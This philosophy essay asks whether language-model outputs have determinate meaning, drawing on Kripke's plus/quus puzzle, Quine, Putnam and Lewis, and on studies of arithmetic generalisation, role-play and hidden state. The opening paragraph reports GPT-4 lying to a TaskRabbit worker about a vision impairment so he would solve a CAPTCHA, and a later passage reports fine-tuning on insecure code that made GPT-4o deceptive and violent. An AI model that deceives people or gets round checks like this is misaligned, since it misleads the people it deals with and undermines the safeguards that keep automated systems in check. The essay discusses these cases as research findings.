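Millière and Buckner make a partial concession because of a test in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The model needed somebody to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to do it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told him it had a vision impairment, and he helped.

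This looks much like a communicative intention. The reply could serve its purpose only if the worker recognised it as an attempt to tell him something and believed it for that reason. The reply also fits the stated plan and the larger task. However, the testers had set the task and asked for the reasoning, and a system good at continuing stories might write a lie after a plan to lie. An interpretationist can answer that the plan still helps to predict what the model told the worker. But a single exchange covers very few circumstances, so we can't infer from it whether the intention would have lasted.

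Longer tasks can provide more evidence. By 2025, developers were using models as agents that worked for hours with access to files and other software. Suppose a company asks such an agent to draft an announcement of its chief executive's retirement. The agent reads the accounts, writes in its notes that investors need reassurance, and includes the retirement sentence. Later it finds a large unpaid loan and deletes the sentence, but keeps a paragraph about the executive's new board seats. The deletion makes sense if the sentence was about the company, but is hard to explain if it was about the executive.

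Such an agent's behaviour also bears on Stone and Stojnić's doubt about whether models commit themselves to anything. An agent that books a train, stops searching for flights and arranges the rest of a trip around the arrival time is doing what they say an intention requires. It also does more than produce suitable replies, so it is harder to argue that it only wants to play a chat game.

But much of this stability may come from the agent's notes. If somebody replaced them halfway through, the agent's aims might change completely. The notes also need interpreting, and "mention her strong position" would help only because it happens to be clearer than the sentence it led to. In Millière and Buckner's original paragraph, the model has no accounts to check or investors to reassure. Charity doesn't help there either, because both readings make the model equally sensible and truthful.

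## Do dispositions single out one content?

The direct dispositional view and interpretationism both need a model's dispositions to favour one content over its rivals. English allows only two readings of the retirement sentence, and a model that reliably answers "the company" favours one of them. But Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that every word also has infinitely many rival meanings that no dictionary lists, and that a speaker's dispositions can't rule them all out. If he is right, neither a model's dispositions nor a journalist's settle even that "company" means company, so the argument may not count against models in particular.

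### Plus and quus

Imagine somebody who has never added a number as large as 57. (Everybody has added only finitely many numbers, so some figure could play this role for anyone.) Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. Perhaps she has always meant a function that Kripke calls quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

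All her past answers fit both functions. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, and questions only which function her word "plus" stood for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that he also grants her a perfect memory and lets her cite any fact about her mind or behaviour. He claims that even an observer who knew everything about her would find nothing that made "plus" mean addition, so the problem is not a lack of evidence. Kripke thinks the suggestion that she meant quus is crazy, but that if it is false, some fact must make it false.

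She might reply that she learned a general rule for adding two numbers, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which agrees with counting for every heap she has met so far but differs from it for some later ones. Any rule she cites to explain "count" will contain words that he can reinterpret in the same way.

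A language model's training text contains only finitely many sums, so some quus-like rule fits all of them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) compares this text to the speaker's history of use.

The obvious reply is that she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her what 68 plus 57 is. Semantic dispositionalism holds that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. The direct dispositional view of models is a theory of this kind. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, and that they concern what a speaker will do, not what she should do.

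### Numbers too long to add

Some numbers are so long that a person would die before hearing them in full, so she has no disposition to add them. Kripke therefore redefines quus to differ from addition only for these numbers, which means that every answer she would ever give fits both functions.

In a model, the limit is exact. If a model can take in at most a million tokens, and no token holds more than three digits, it can't take in a number with more than three million digits. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens and room for *N* of them, the number of possible inputs is at most

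$$V+V^2+\dots+V^N$$

A language model whose context window holds at most three million digits has an enormous but finite number of possible inputs. At a fixed temperature, the model assigns a probability to every answer for each input, so one could in principle list all its dispositions in a table. Even if every sum in the table were right, the table would fit both addition and a rule that matches addition except that it gives 5 for any number longer than three million digits.

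Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend beyond anything that will happen. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if somebody strikes it on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps people are disposed to add enormous numbers in the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives Paul Boghossian's answer. The glass would still be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to take in such numbers. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to become world champion as she is now.

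Kripke adds that nobody knows what a speaker would do if her brain were made much larger. She might go insane or start following a quus-like rule. A dispositionalist could stipulate that the larger brain would carry out her intention to add, but the sceptic asked what made it an intention to *add*.

A model is more like the glass in this respect. Engineers can often run a network on longer inputs than it was trained on without changing its settings. So there is a discoverable fact about how its dispositions extend to longer inputs, at least up to a point.

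### A test with longer numbers

Barman and colleagues ran experiments of this kind. In one, they fine-tuned small models on additions up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got 76 per cent of sums right in that range and none right with numbers of 21 or 22 digits. A method that helps the network line up the digits in columns raised these figures to 92 and 73 per cent, but accuracy fell to 34 per cent with numbers of 23 or 24 digits.

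These results are a problem for a dispositionalist who wants to idealise the model's dispositions. If "plus" in this model's output means whatever function its answers would follow on longer numbers, it means a function whose values become erratic somewhere after 20 digits, rather than addition.

In their main experiments, Barman and colleagues tested ten models whose weights anyone can download. They paired each of 214 school word problems with another that had the same structure. In one problem, Janet collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for \$2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53 of them and sells the rest for \$17 each. Each model had to turn the first problem into a formula, here $(a-b-c)d$, and then apply its own formula to the second.

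Qwen3-32B solved 92 per cent of the second problems when asked directly and 87 per cent using its formula. When the largest quantity had 13 digits, its accuracy with the formula fell to 44 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59 to 2 per cent, although it still found the right formula for more than 85 per cent of the problems. So the models could often state a general rule that they couldn't reliably apply.

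In another experiment, the prompt supplied a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit, and the models had to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of those 90 correct answers had correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote steps that led to 100000 and then gave the correct answer, 96460. Similarly, OLMo-2-32B got 57 per cent of 500 yes-or-no geometry questions right when given the rule, but only 18 per cent with sound reasoning.

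According to Barman and colleagues, the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse in models' addition on longer numbers. That seems wrong, because Kripke's sceptical argument applies equally to a model that never makes a mistake. Correct answers to a million sums would still fit infinitely many rules. Failure also doesn't show that a model means something other than addition, since a child who loses her place in a 35-digit sum doesn't mean quus.

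The models also had no calculator, the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off, and all ten date from 2024 or 2025, so current systems may do much better. But the study shows that correct answers are weak evidence of which rule, if any, produced them, and that a model's written steps may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Asking a model to explain itself may therefore be an unreliable way to learn what it means.

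### Answers that are always wrong

Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when someone asks him for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and has made a mistake. But if he means whatever function his answers follow, then 28 is the right answer for that function, and he can never be systematically wrong.

A model's probabilities include its mistakes too. If it outputs 125 for 68 + 57 with probability *p*, then over many independent samples the ratio of wrong answers to right ones approaches

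$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If *p* is 0.97 (an invented figure), the ratio is about 0.03. A dispositionalist can exclude these errors by counting only the most frequent answer, but that doesn't help with Smith, or with a model whose most frequent answer to a long sum is wrong.

Jared Warren proposes counting only a speaker's stable dispositions in normal situations, when she is clear-headed and not drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can be clear-headed and still be wrong. A description of normal situations would guarantee that people's answers reveal what they mean only if it excluded every quus-like meaning, and it is hard to see how it could do that without mentioning meaning.

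Clear-headedness is even harder to define for a model. Perhaps the model should have its reasoning mode on, or have a calculator. But if developers choose these conditions because the model then adds correctly, they are using addition to pick out the dispositions that were supposed to explain why the model means addition.

Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, thinks the trouble comes from tying a word's meaning to one privileged set of dispositions. He would instead give a speaker's words the meanings that best fit everything she holds true or is disposed to hold true. This is a form of the charity that Davidson and Lewis recommended. A speaker who calls a badly lit raccoon a "cat" is mistaken because she would call it a "raccoon" from closer up and doesn't believe that cats turn into raccoons. Similarly, Smith presumably agrees that 19 + 19 is two less than 20 + 20, so his answer of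 28 conflicts with other things he accepts.

Jackman uses the same idea against the finitude objection. Someone adding 1 to a number that ends in 7 changes the 7 to an 8 and ignores the other digits, however many there are. She would reject 5 as the sum of two immense numbers without adding them. She would also accept that $x+(y+1)=(x+y)+1$ without checking how large $x$ and $y$ were, whereas someone who meant quus would have to check. Jackman admits that this is only a start, because other rival functions differ from addition by a single digit in some immense sum.

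This reply applies at least partly to models. One could change the early digits of a long number and see whether the last digit of the model's answer stays the same. If it does at every length tested, we have some reason to interpret "plus" as addition even where the model gets the full sum wrong. A charitable interpreter would probably also take Qwen3-32B to mean addition, despite its garbled steps, because its answers are often right and no simple alternative fits the steps any better. It is harder to say what a model holds true, since it will also write fiction and agree with leading questions.

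### What a speaker should answer

Kripke thought that nearly all his objections to the dispositional account came down to its failure to explain why a speaker *should* give one answer rather than another. If somebody means addition by "plus", she should answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57, even if she is tired and says 135. A 97 per cent chance of outputting 125 describes how a model will behave, but it doesn't make the other 3 per cent of its answers wrong.

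How much this objection adds to the first two depends on what "should" means. Nearly everyone agrees that a meaningful word applies correctly to some things and not to others. If Kripke means only this, then whatever makes "plus" stand for addition also makes 135 an incorrect answer, and a dispositionalist who could answer the first two objections would have answered the third.

Other philosophers think that meaning something by a word creates an obligation to use it in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hattiangadi as a critic of this stronger claim, for work that predates her paper with Schoubye. If the claim were true, it would be harder to show that models mean something by their words than that people do, because it is unclear whether a model can have obligations.

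Jackman says that a speaker can justify her answer by showing that it fits the rest of her usage. A chatbot would do something comparable if it withdrew the answer 135 when a user pointed out the extra ten. The sceptic can reply that withdrawing an answer is just another of the chatbot's dispositions, but he can say the same about a person who corrects herself, so the reply doesn't distinguish her from the chatbot.

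### Swapping Paris and Rome

Kripke's rival meanings differ from a word's ordinary meaning in cases that nobody has reached, but W. V. O. Quine described rivals that agree with it in every case. In his example, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. One translator translates the word as "rabbit" and another as "undetached rabbit part". An undetached rabbit part is present whenever a rabbit is, so the situations in which the speaker agrees to "Gavagai" fit both translations.

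The translator could point at the rabbit's ear and then at its foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the words she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". If so, "yes" is the right answer whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part". Quine thought that there were no facts about meaning beyond those fixed by people's dispositions to verbal behaviour, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

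Putnam generalised the problem in 1977, and a language with two names and one predicate is enough to show how. Let "a" name Paris and "b" name Rome, and let "F" apply to Paris only. Then swap the cities throughout:

| | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "a" names | Paris | Rome |
| "b" names | Rome | Paris |
| "F" applies to | Paris only | Rome only |
| "Fa" | true | true |
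| "Fb" | false | false |

"Not Fb", "Fa and not Fb" and "Something is F" also keep their truth values, because these depend only on what the names and the predicate pick out. The same trick works with any number of objects. Let *I* be the ordinary interpretation and $\pi$ any one-to-one reshuffling of the objects. Define the new interpretation by

$$I'(a)=\pi(I(a)),\qquad I'(F)=\{\pi(x): x\in I(F)\}$$

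Then "F" originally applied to *I*(a) if and only if it now applies to *I*′(a). Since every sentence keeps its truth value, an interpreter applying charity can't choose between the two interpretations by looking for the one that makes more sentences true.

Suppose "F" ordinarily means "contains the Louvre". On the swapped interpretation it could mean "contains the Colosseum", and "Fa" would be true because Rome contains the Colosseum. But if the Louvre moved to Lyon, "Fa" would become false on the ordinary interpretation and stay true on the swapped one. To prevent this, the swapped "F" must apply to Rome in exactly the circumstances in which Paris contains the Louvre. No possible change in the world would then make "Fa" true on one interpretation and false on the other.

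The swap therefore changes what the parts of a sentence refer to, but not when the whole sentence is true. It can't turn the company reading of the retirement sentence into the executive reading, because one can be true when the other is false. At most, it shows that nothing settles what "the company" refers to. There could still be a fact about whether the sentence is true if the company was weeks from insolvency.

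### English and English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of English* has the same structure. English* is a language whose words differ in meaning from ours, but whose texts could train the same model. Changing the meaning of "rain" alone would change what people write about umbrellas, but a swap like Putnam's adjusts the meanings of all the words together, so every sentence would be true in the same circumstances as before. Speakers would then have the same reasons to write each sentence, and the training texts could match word for word.

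It is hard to say what would make such a community speak English* rather than English. Its members write the same texts as we do and would answer every question in the same words. If nothing else distinguishes them from us, English* is just an odd description of English, and the example doesn't show that two models with the same settings could produce words with different meanings.

Dispositions to produce text don't fix reference by themselves. If a distant planet duplicated Earth down to the last library, its inhabitants' word "Paris" would refer to the city on their planet. A model trained there would have the same parameters as one trained here, and so the same dispositions, but it would be odd to say that its outputs were about our Paris. The example doesn't show that a model's words lack reference, because the history that gives "Paris" its reference on each planet also produced the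 model's training text.

This counts against the ambitious version of the direct dispositional view, which says that dispositions give a model's words even their standing meanings. The modest version avoids this problem because it says that dispositions only select among readings that a public language already allows.

### What might rule out the rivals

Lewis thought that the world helps determine what words mean. Green things resemble one another much more than "grue" things do, where something is grue if it is green before a certain date or blue afterwards. Lewis proposed that when several interpretations fit a speaker's use, the correct one gives her words the most natural meanings. On his view, quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" than addition, and rabbits are more natural than undetached rabbit parts. The predicate that applies to Rome whenever Paris contains the Louvre is also unnatural.

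Putnam held that adding a constraint achieves nothing, because a sceptic can reinterpret the words used to state it. But Lewis's constraint doesn't depend on what anyone means by "natural". If some groupings really are more natural than others, meanings that match those groupings are better candidates, whether or not anyone has a word for naturalness.

Lewis's appeal to naturalness applies equally to models and people, because it concerns the candidate meanings and not the speaker's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a standard objection, that his view seems to make it mysterious how people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which functions are natural. This objection has less force for models, because nobody has to assume that they have such knowledge. Boghossian sees no single notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical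 functions, and this objection applies to models and people alike.

Naturalness also can't single out one content by itself. "Contains the Colosseum" is no less natural than "contains the Louvre", so naturalness doesn't explain why "a" names Paris in the simplest version of the swap. Causal history explains it, because people got the name "Paris" from dealings with Paris, and models got it from texts by those people.

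But naturalness is more useful than causal history in some cases. Whenever a rabbit causes something, its undetached parts are there to cause it too, so causal history can't settle which of them "rabbit" refers to. Numbers don't cause anything, so no chain of events leads from addition to the word "plus". The functions that training gives a network's internal states don't help here, because training rewards correct sums only for the numbers that come up in training. A defender of determinate content probably needs causal history to fix what names refer to and naturalness to fix what words such as "plus" mean.

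Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the individual speaker. Members of a community may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs often enough, and if his mistakes look like slips in a procedure they recognise. This practice is useful because anyone who wants to buy five apples has reason to know which grocers count as she does.

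By this standard, people could often say that a chatbot means addition. Qwen3-32B is a harder case because its sums usually agreed with ours at short lengths, but its written steps usually didn't. Barman and colleagues add that a community keeps correcting its speakers, whereas a model in a test faces a fixed list of judgements about fixed cases. Outside tests, however, users correct chatbots every day, and developers use people's judgements of the answers to train later models.

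The more serious worry is that the debate requires a fact that makes it true that a speaker means addition, and this solution offers only conditions under which people may *say* so. Someone who accepted it for chatbots could call the retirement sentence determinate in ordinary conversation, but not in the sense that there is a fact about which reading is correct.

In *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, Lane argues that theories of meaning based on dispositions, causes or communities all assume that speakers can use the same sign more than once. Wittgenstein asked how somebody who continues the series 2, 2, 2 knows what counts as writing the same figure again, and Lane argues that a theory meant to explain rules can't take this for granted. Software gives every occurrence of a token the same number, so models seem less exposed to this problem. But engineers decided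 which electrical states count as the same number, so Lane could ask what makes two of their decisions alike.

### Whether people are any better off

Kripke, Quine and Putnam all raised these problems about people, so the problems don't depend on how language models work. If dispositions don't determine what a model means by "plus", they don't determine what a mathematician means by it either.

Appealing to the mathematician's intentions doesn't help, because her intention to add is also a state of a finite person, and the sceptic can ask what makes it an intention to add rather than to quadd. As Boghossian pointed out, the argument applies to anything that is supposed to have content, including thoughts. This is awkward for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who explain implicit beliefs by a correspondence between units in the mind and parts of the world. A reshuffling like Putnam's would produce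 another correspondence from the same units. Something must tie one of Sita's two concepts for "bat" to the animal, just as something must tie the word to it.

An intentionalist could hold that the contents of human thoughts are basic facts, which nothing more fundamental explains. Boghossian is sympathetic to this view. Kripke called a similar proposal about meaning desperate, because it leaves such states mysterious. To favour people over models, the intentionalist would also have to argue that models have no basic contents of their own. That would be hard to argue, since nobody has said how to detect a basic content.

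For people and models alike, then, either something besides dispositions helps to fix meaning, or some indeterminacy is unavoidable. Jackman suggests that a little indeterminacy is tolerable. He says that most people, and even most philosophers, are comfortable with the idea that words like "table" have no exact boundary. If "plus" is indeterminate only for numbers too long to read, nobody will ever encounter a pair of numbers for which the indeterminacy matters.

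Some difficulties affect models more than people. A mathematician with a pencil can add 21-digit numbers, while the small Qwen model failed at a length just beyond its training, so its dispositions support addition over a much narrower range. A model trained only on text also depends on other people's dealings with rabbits and cities. If their words were indeterminate, its words would be too. A person can at least point at the rabbit, although Quine argues that pointing does not settle what a word refers to. These differences could shrink as models improve at arithmetic and take in images, and they give no reason to think that a model's "Madrid" is indeterminate while a journalist's is not.

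Quus-like rivals also have little bearing on the retirement sentence. Once history, naturalness or something else has given its words their English meanings, the two readings lead to different answers to a short question that any chatbot can process. If a model names the company in 92 of 100 answers, quus-like rivals give us no more reason to doubt the company reading than to doubt what a journalist meant. If it names the company in only 55, even a complete solution to Kripke's problem would not decide between the readings, because both are natural and their words have the same history.

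## Whose dispositions count: the model, the character or the conversation?

A disposition has to belong to something. So far it has been enough to say that "the model" would name the company in 92 of 100 answers, but the same model can behave very differently in different conversations. Suppose one user tells it to answer as an ornithologist and another tells it to answer as someone who believes birds are government drones. Asked what pigeons eat, it might output "seeds" in the first conversation and "nothing, they recharge on power lines" in the second. Anyone who attributes both answers to a single believer has to accept that its beliefs about pigeons are inconsistent.

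The retirement sentence raises the same problem. A model prompted to play a financial reporter may explain the sentence as being about the company, while the same model prompted to play a headhunter may explain it as being about the executive. Which explanations matter depends on whose sentence it was. It could belong to the network's weights, the assistant character that developers train the network to play, a single conversation, or the product that a company deploys.

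### The weights

The weights, which are the network's settings after training, have both the ornithologist's dispositions and the conspiracy theorist's, each conditional on a prompt.

The direct dispositional view can accept this. Each time the retirement sentence occurs, only the probabilities given its context bear on its meaning. The weights might favour the executive reading after a headhunter's prompt, just as Sita might have meant something else by "bat" if she had been talking about cricket. So the weights support the company reading in the paragraph about sales, but neither reading in Millière and Buckner's original paragraph.

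Random sampling likewise threatens a sentence's content only if the model gives conflicting explanations of that sentence in the same context.

Interpretationists have more trouble attributing beliefs and desires to the weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out three reasons Chalmers gives for denying that users talk to the model itself. A model is an abstract function, which might never run on any computer. It doesn't change during a conversation. And its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one set of beliefs and desires. An intention to tell a reader about a company begins during a conversation, but the weights are the same before and after it begins, so at most they have a standing tendency to produce such intentions.

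### Playing a part

Perhaps the intentions belong to a character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) defend a version of this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A chatbot's software puts a description of a helpful assistant before the user's first message, and the model continues the text as someone fitting that description plausibly would. The conversation can add to the description or override it, which is how users in 2023 got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to threaten them and declare its love. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a hidden self with its own aims chooses the characters. The model can play a character who has beliefs and intentions, but they think it makes little sense to attribute these literally to the system playing it.

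Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser, because it doesn't begin with one fully specified character. Many characters fit the text so far, and each new line rules some of them out. They call this a "superposition" of characters.

Their account concerns models straight out of pre-training, and they say it is unclear how further training affects it. Later work suggests that training gives some characters a special status. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and compared each model's internal activity across the roles. In all three models, the roles differed most along a dimension running from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and it began giving violent and deceptive answers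 to questions unrelated to programming. Beckmann and Butlin infer that at least two characters, the assistant and an "evil" one, are stable enough to identify again in different conversations.

They also cite a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that a model's internal signal for whether a claim is true depends on the character it is playing. If this holds generally, there may be no fact about what the model itself takes to be true beyond what its characters take to be true, and an interpreter has good reason to attribute beliefs to the characters.

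The assistant character is disposed to answer helpfully, admit mistakes and ask what a user means. These dispositions are too general to settle what it said about one chief executive. A well-trained assistant might say that the sentence is ambiguous if asked about the original paragraph.

Two characters can also disagree about what a sentence means. Suppose a user asks for a story that is narrated by the executive's bitter rival and includes the retirement sentence. When the user asks the rival about the sentence, the rival says it was a dig at a woman who ruined the company and did well out of it. When the user then asks the assistant, it answers in its own voice that the sentence could mean either thing. It seems natural to let the rival's explanation settle what the sentence means in the story, as we would with a novelist's narrator. Mallory could accept this, since on his view the story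 is a fiction inside the larger fiction that the assistant is talking to us.

### A conversation or a product

Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He rejects the view that they talk to hardware, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many users at once. A more promising candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. But a product may switch models partway through a conversation, for example to one that reasons at greater length. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

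Beckmann and Butlin think that the interlocutor changes when a different model takes over the conversation. A network stores vectors for the tokens it has processed and uses them to produce later ones. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A state representing "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the "rabbit" state, and might continue "grew into a lifelong habit". By contrast, the same model running on another server can rebuild almost exactly the same states from the text.

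This matters if one model writes the retirement sentence and another answers a question about it. On the thread view, the interlocutor who produced the sentence is also the one explaining it to the user. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, the user is like an editor who asks a journalist's colleague what the journalist meant. The colleague's answer may be sensible, but it has no special authority.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, locate the character in the exchange between user and model, where each predicts what the other will do. They are replying to Jonathan Birch, who thinks that the lasting companion users seem to meet is an illusion, because different computers may handle successive steps in a conversation and only the transcript connects those steps. If Keeling and Street are right, a character can survive a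 change of model.

But the user doesn't help to determine what the retirement sentence meant. If she replies "Good to hear the business is healthy" and the model builds on this, the conversation continues on the company reading. A different reply could just as easily have led to the executive reading. Sita's hearers couldn't make her sentence mean something about sporting equipment by misunderstanding it, and a user's misunderstanding shouldn't change what a model's sentence meant either.

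The deployed product includes everything else that affects the output, such as hidden instructions, memory and tools. Suppose a recruitment firm instructs its chatbot to help executives find their next post. Given only the original paragraph, the weights might name the company in 55 of 100 answers. Given the firm's instructions as well, the chatbot might name the executive in 95 (an invented figure, like the others). The visible text is the same, but the product's dispositions favour the executive reading.

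On the direct dispositional view, the best bearer of the dispositions is therefore the product as it runs in a particular conversation, because that determines the answers a user would get. Awkwardly, a sentence could then have a definite meaning that the user can't recognise, because she can't see the firm's instructions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object to this as they do in the case of Sita, who talks about a car's "boot" in Toronto.

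### The object nobody chose

A product's answers can also give a false impression of what happened earlier. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a user who plays twenty questions with a chatbot and asks it to think of an object. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot, they say, only produces answers consistent with its previous ones. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits. If she regenerates the last reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well, which it wouldn't do if it had picked one at the start.

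Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and then asked about a single number in each trial, with 200 trials per number. A model that had picked a number and answered honestly would say yes to exactly one of the ten. Its probabilities of saying yes should therefore satisfy

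$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid \text{``Is it } i\text{?''})=1$$

For 11 of the models, the sum was roughly zero because they answered no nearly every time. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, and most of its yes answers were for the number seven. But the same version scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0 when it was 1 to 30, so its good score was probably a coincidence.

They also asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things. It avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5 per cent of games. Even when they reminded it of a specified object at every step, it avoided contradictions in only 21 per cent. Most of the contradictions presumably came from bad comparisons, so the game is weak evidence about whether the model had an object in mind.

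Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) come closer to Shanahan's test in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. After four turns of Hangman, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed in the first branch and rejected the other candidates. Four models passed between 2 and 12 per cent of the time when they could use only the visible conversation. In a second task, the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness for a medical student to diagnose, and the same models passed between 2 and 26 per cent of the time.

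Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no such system can keep a secret and reliably answer in line with it. The probability of a reply $y_t$ depends only on the visible history $H_{t-1}$ and the user's latest message $x_t$:

$$y_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid H_{t-1},x_t)$$

If two words still fit the history, these probabilities are the same whichever word is the secret, so the system can't give the right answer for both. However, this argument rules out only a secret that could have been different given the same text. A model whose weights made it settle on "jazz" after a certain opening could answer for "jazz" every time, and a player who saw only the conversation couldn't tell. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) includes the same restriction in its definition of a thought, as hidden information that affects the output and isn't a deterministic function of the visible input.

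Private memory lets a product store a secret that its weights and the visible text couldn't preserve by themselves, as Shanahan and colleagues had anticipated. When Baldelli and colleagues had the software rewrite a hidden note each turn, the four models passed between 76 and 100 per cent of the Hangman tests, though one of them still passed only 18 per cent in the role of the patient. They also tried commercial chatbots running on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such note and discarded their hidden reasoning between turns.

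In most of these tests, "the object I'm thinking of" probably referred to nothing, although a user who is finally told "It was a giraffe" naturally assumes that it had referred to a giraffe all along. Similarly, if the model's explanations of the retirement sentence are split almost evenly, the sentence probably had no settled meaning before anybody asked about it, however confident each explanation sounds.

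However, suppose the first nineteen answers in a game of twenty questions rule out everything except a giraffe. The model would then name a giraffe on every run without having chosen one. The sentence about sales could get its company reading in the same way, because the context leaves only one sensible explanation. On the direct dispositional view, the content is settled in this case. Those who treat dispositions only as evidence would still look for a selection inside the network. The rhyming experiment suggests that networks sometimes select a word before they produce it.

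### "I", "here" and "now"

The choice between model, character and conversation matters most for words whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. The word "I", for example, refers roughly to whoever produces the sentence. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, the linguists Baggio and Murphy object that theories such as Mandelkern and Linzen's can't explain these words. The reference of "I" changes with the speaker, unlike that of "Peano". Baggio and Murphy add that neither a model nor a character it plays seems to occupy the kind of space that would give "I" or "here" a suitable referent.

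"Now" is the easiest of the three to defend, because every output has a date. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training data predates Argentina's 2022 World Cup win, and which outputs that France are the current champions. They describe it as playing a knowledgeable person from 2018. If "current" referred to the period of the training data, the output would be true, but users would rightly correct it, as they would correct a person who hadn't heard that Argentina won.

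"Here" often doesn't refer to a physical place. In "I'm here to help" it means roughly "in this conversation", and in "Here is the recipe" it points to the text that follows. A travel app that knows the user's location can use "here" for the street she is standing in. But if a chatbot with no such information outputs "It's raining here", Baggio and Murphy seem to be right. Nobody would check the weather at the data centre to find out whether this is true, and if several data centres contributed to the reply, there might be no single place to check.

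The word "I" in a language model's output has too many possible referents. "I am helping thousands of people at the moment" may be true of the product but is false of a single conversation. "I have learned your name since we started" may be true of the conversation but is false of the weights, which haven't changed. When Shanahan and colleagues asked ChatGPT about this in 2023, it answered that its "I" could refer to a specific instance or to ChatGPT as a whole. That answer is weak evidence about ChatGPT, but people use "I" flexibly too, as when a driver says "I'm parked outside" and means her car.

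One could let "I" refer to whichever candidate the rest of the sentence can sensibly describe. By contrast, choosing the candidate that makes the sentence true would make it very hard for a chatbot to say anything false about itself.

Role play makes this harder. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) includes replies from a Llama model prompted to play an engineer. Asked whether it was a large language model, it answered, "I am a large language model, but I'm also an engineer". "I" can hardly switch mid-sentence from referring to the network to referring to an imaginary person. When the researchers altered the network's internal activity to push it away from the assistant character, it answered that it was not a large language model. This is false if "I" refers to the network, but may be true in the story if it refers to the engineer.

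Baggio and Murphy suggest that the characters, rather than the models, might count as members of our linguistic community. They also propose that a chatbot's text can be about electrons without referring to them, because the same text would be about electrons if a person had written it. This proposal doesn't explain what a chatbot's "I" is about, because if a person had written "I am tired", it would have been about that person.

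### "I am in pain"

These uncertainties affect what a chatbot's reports about itself mean, so we have to address them before asking whether the reports are true. If a model playing a patient for a medical student outputs "I am in pain," the sentence is about the imagined patient, and no fact about the network could make it false. If the same words appear in an ordinary conversation with the assistant, "I" might refer to the model, the character or the conversation.

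If "I" in the report "I am in pain" refers to the weights, and weights are an abstract function, the report is false whether or not AI systems can be conscious, because an abstract function can't feel pain. If "I" refers to the conversation or the product, the report could be true only if a conversation or a product can feel pain. Beckmann and Butlin note that Birch thinks consciousness is plausible, if anywhere, only in the hardware or in a single forward pass, the computation that yields one token. But no single pass produces the whole sentence "I am in pain", which takes several. If "I" refers to the hardware, one machine may produce "I am in pain" for one user while producing "I feel fine" for another.

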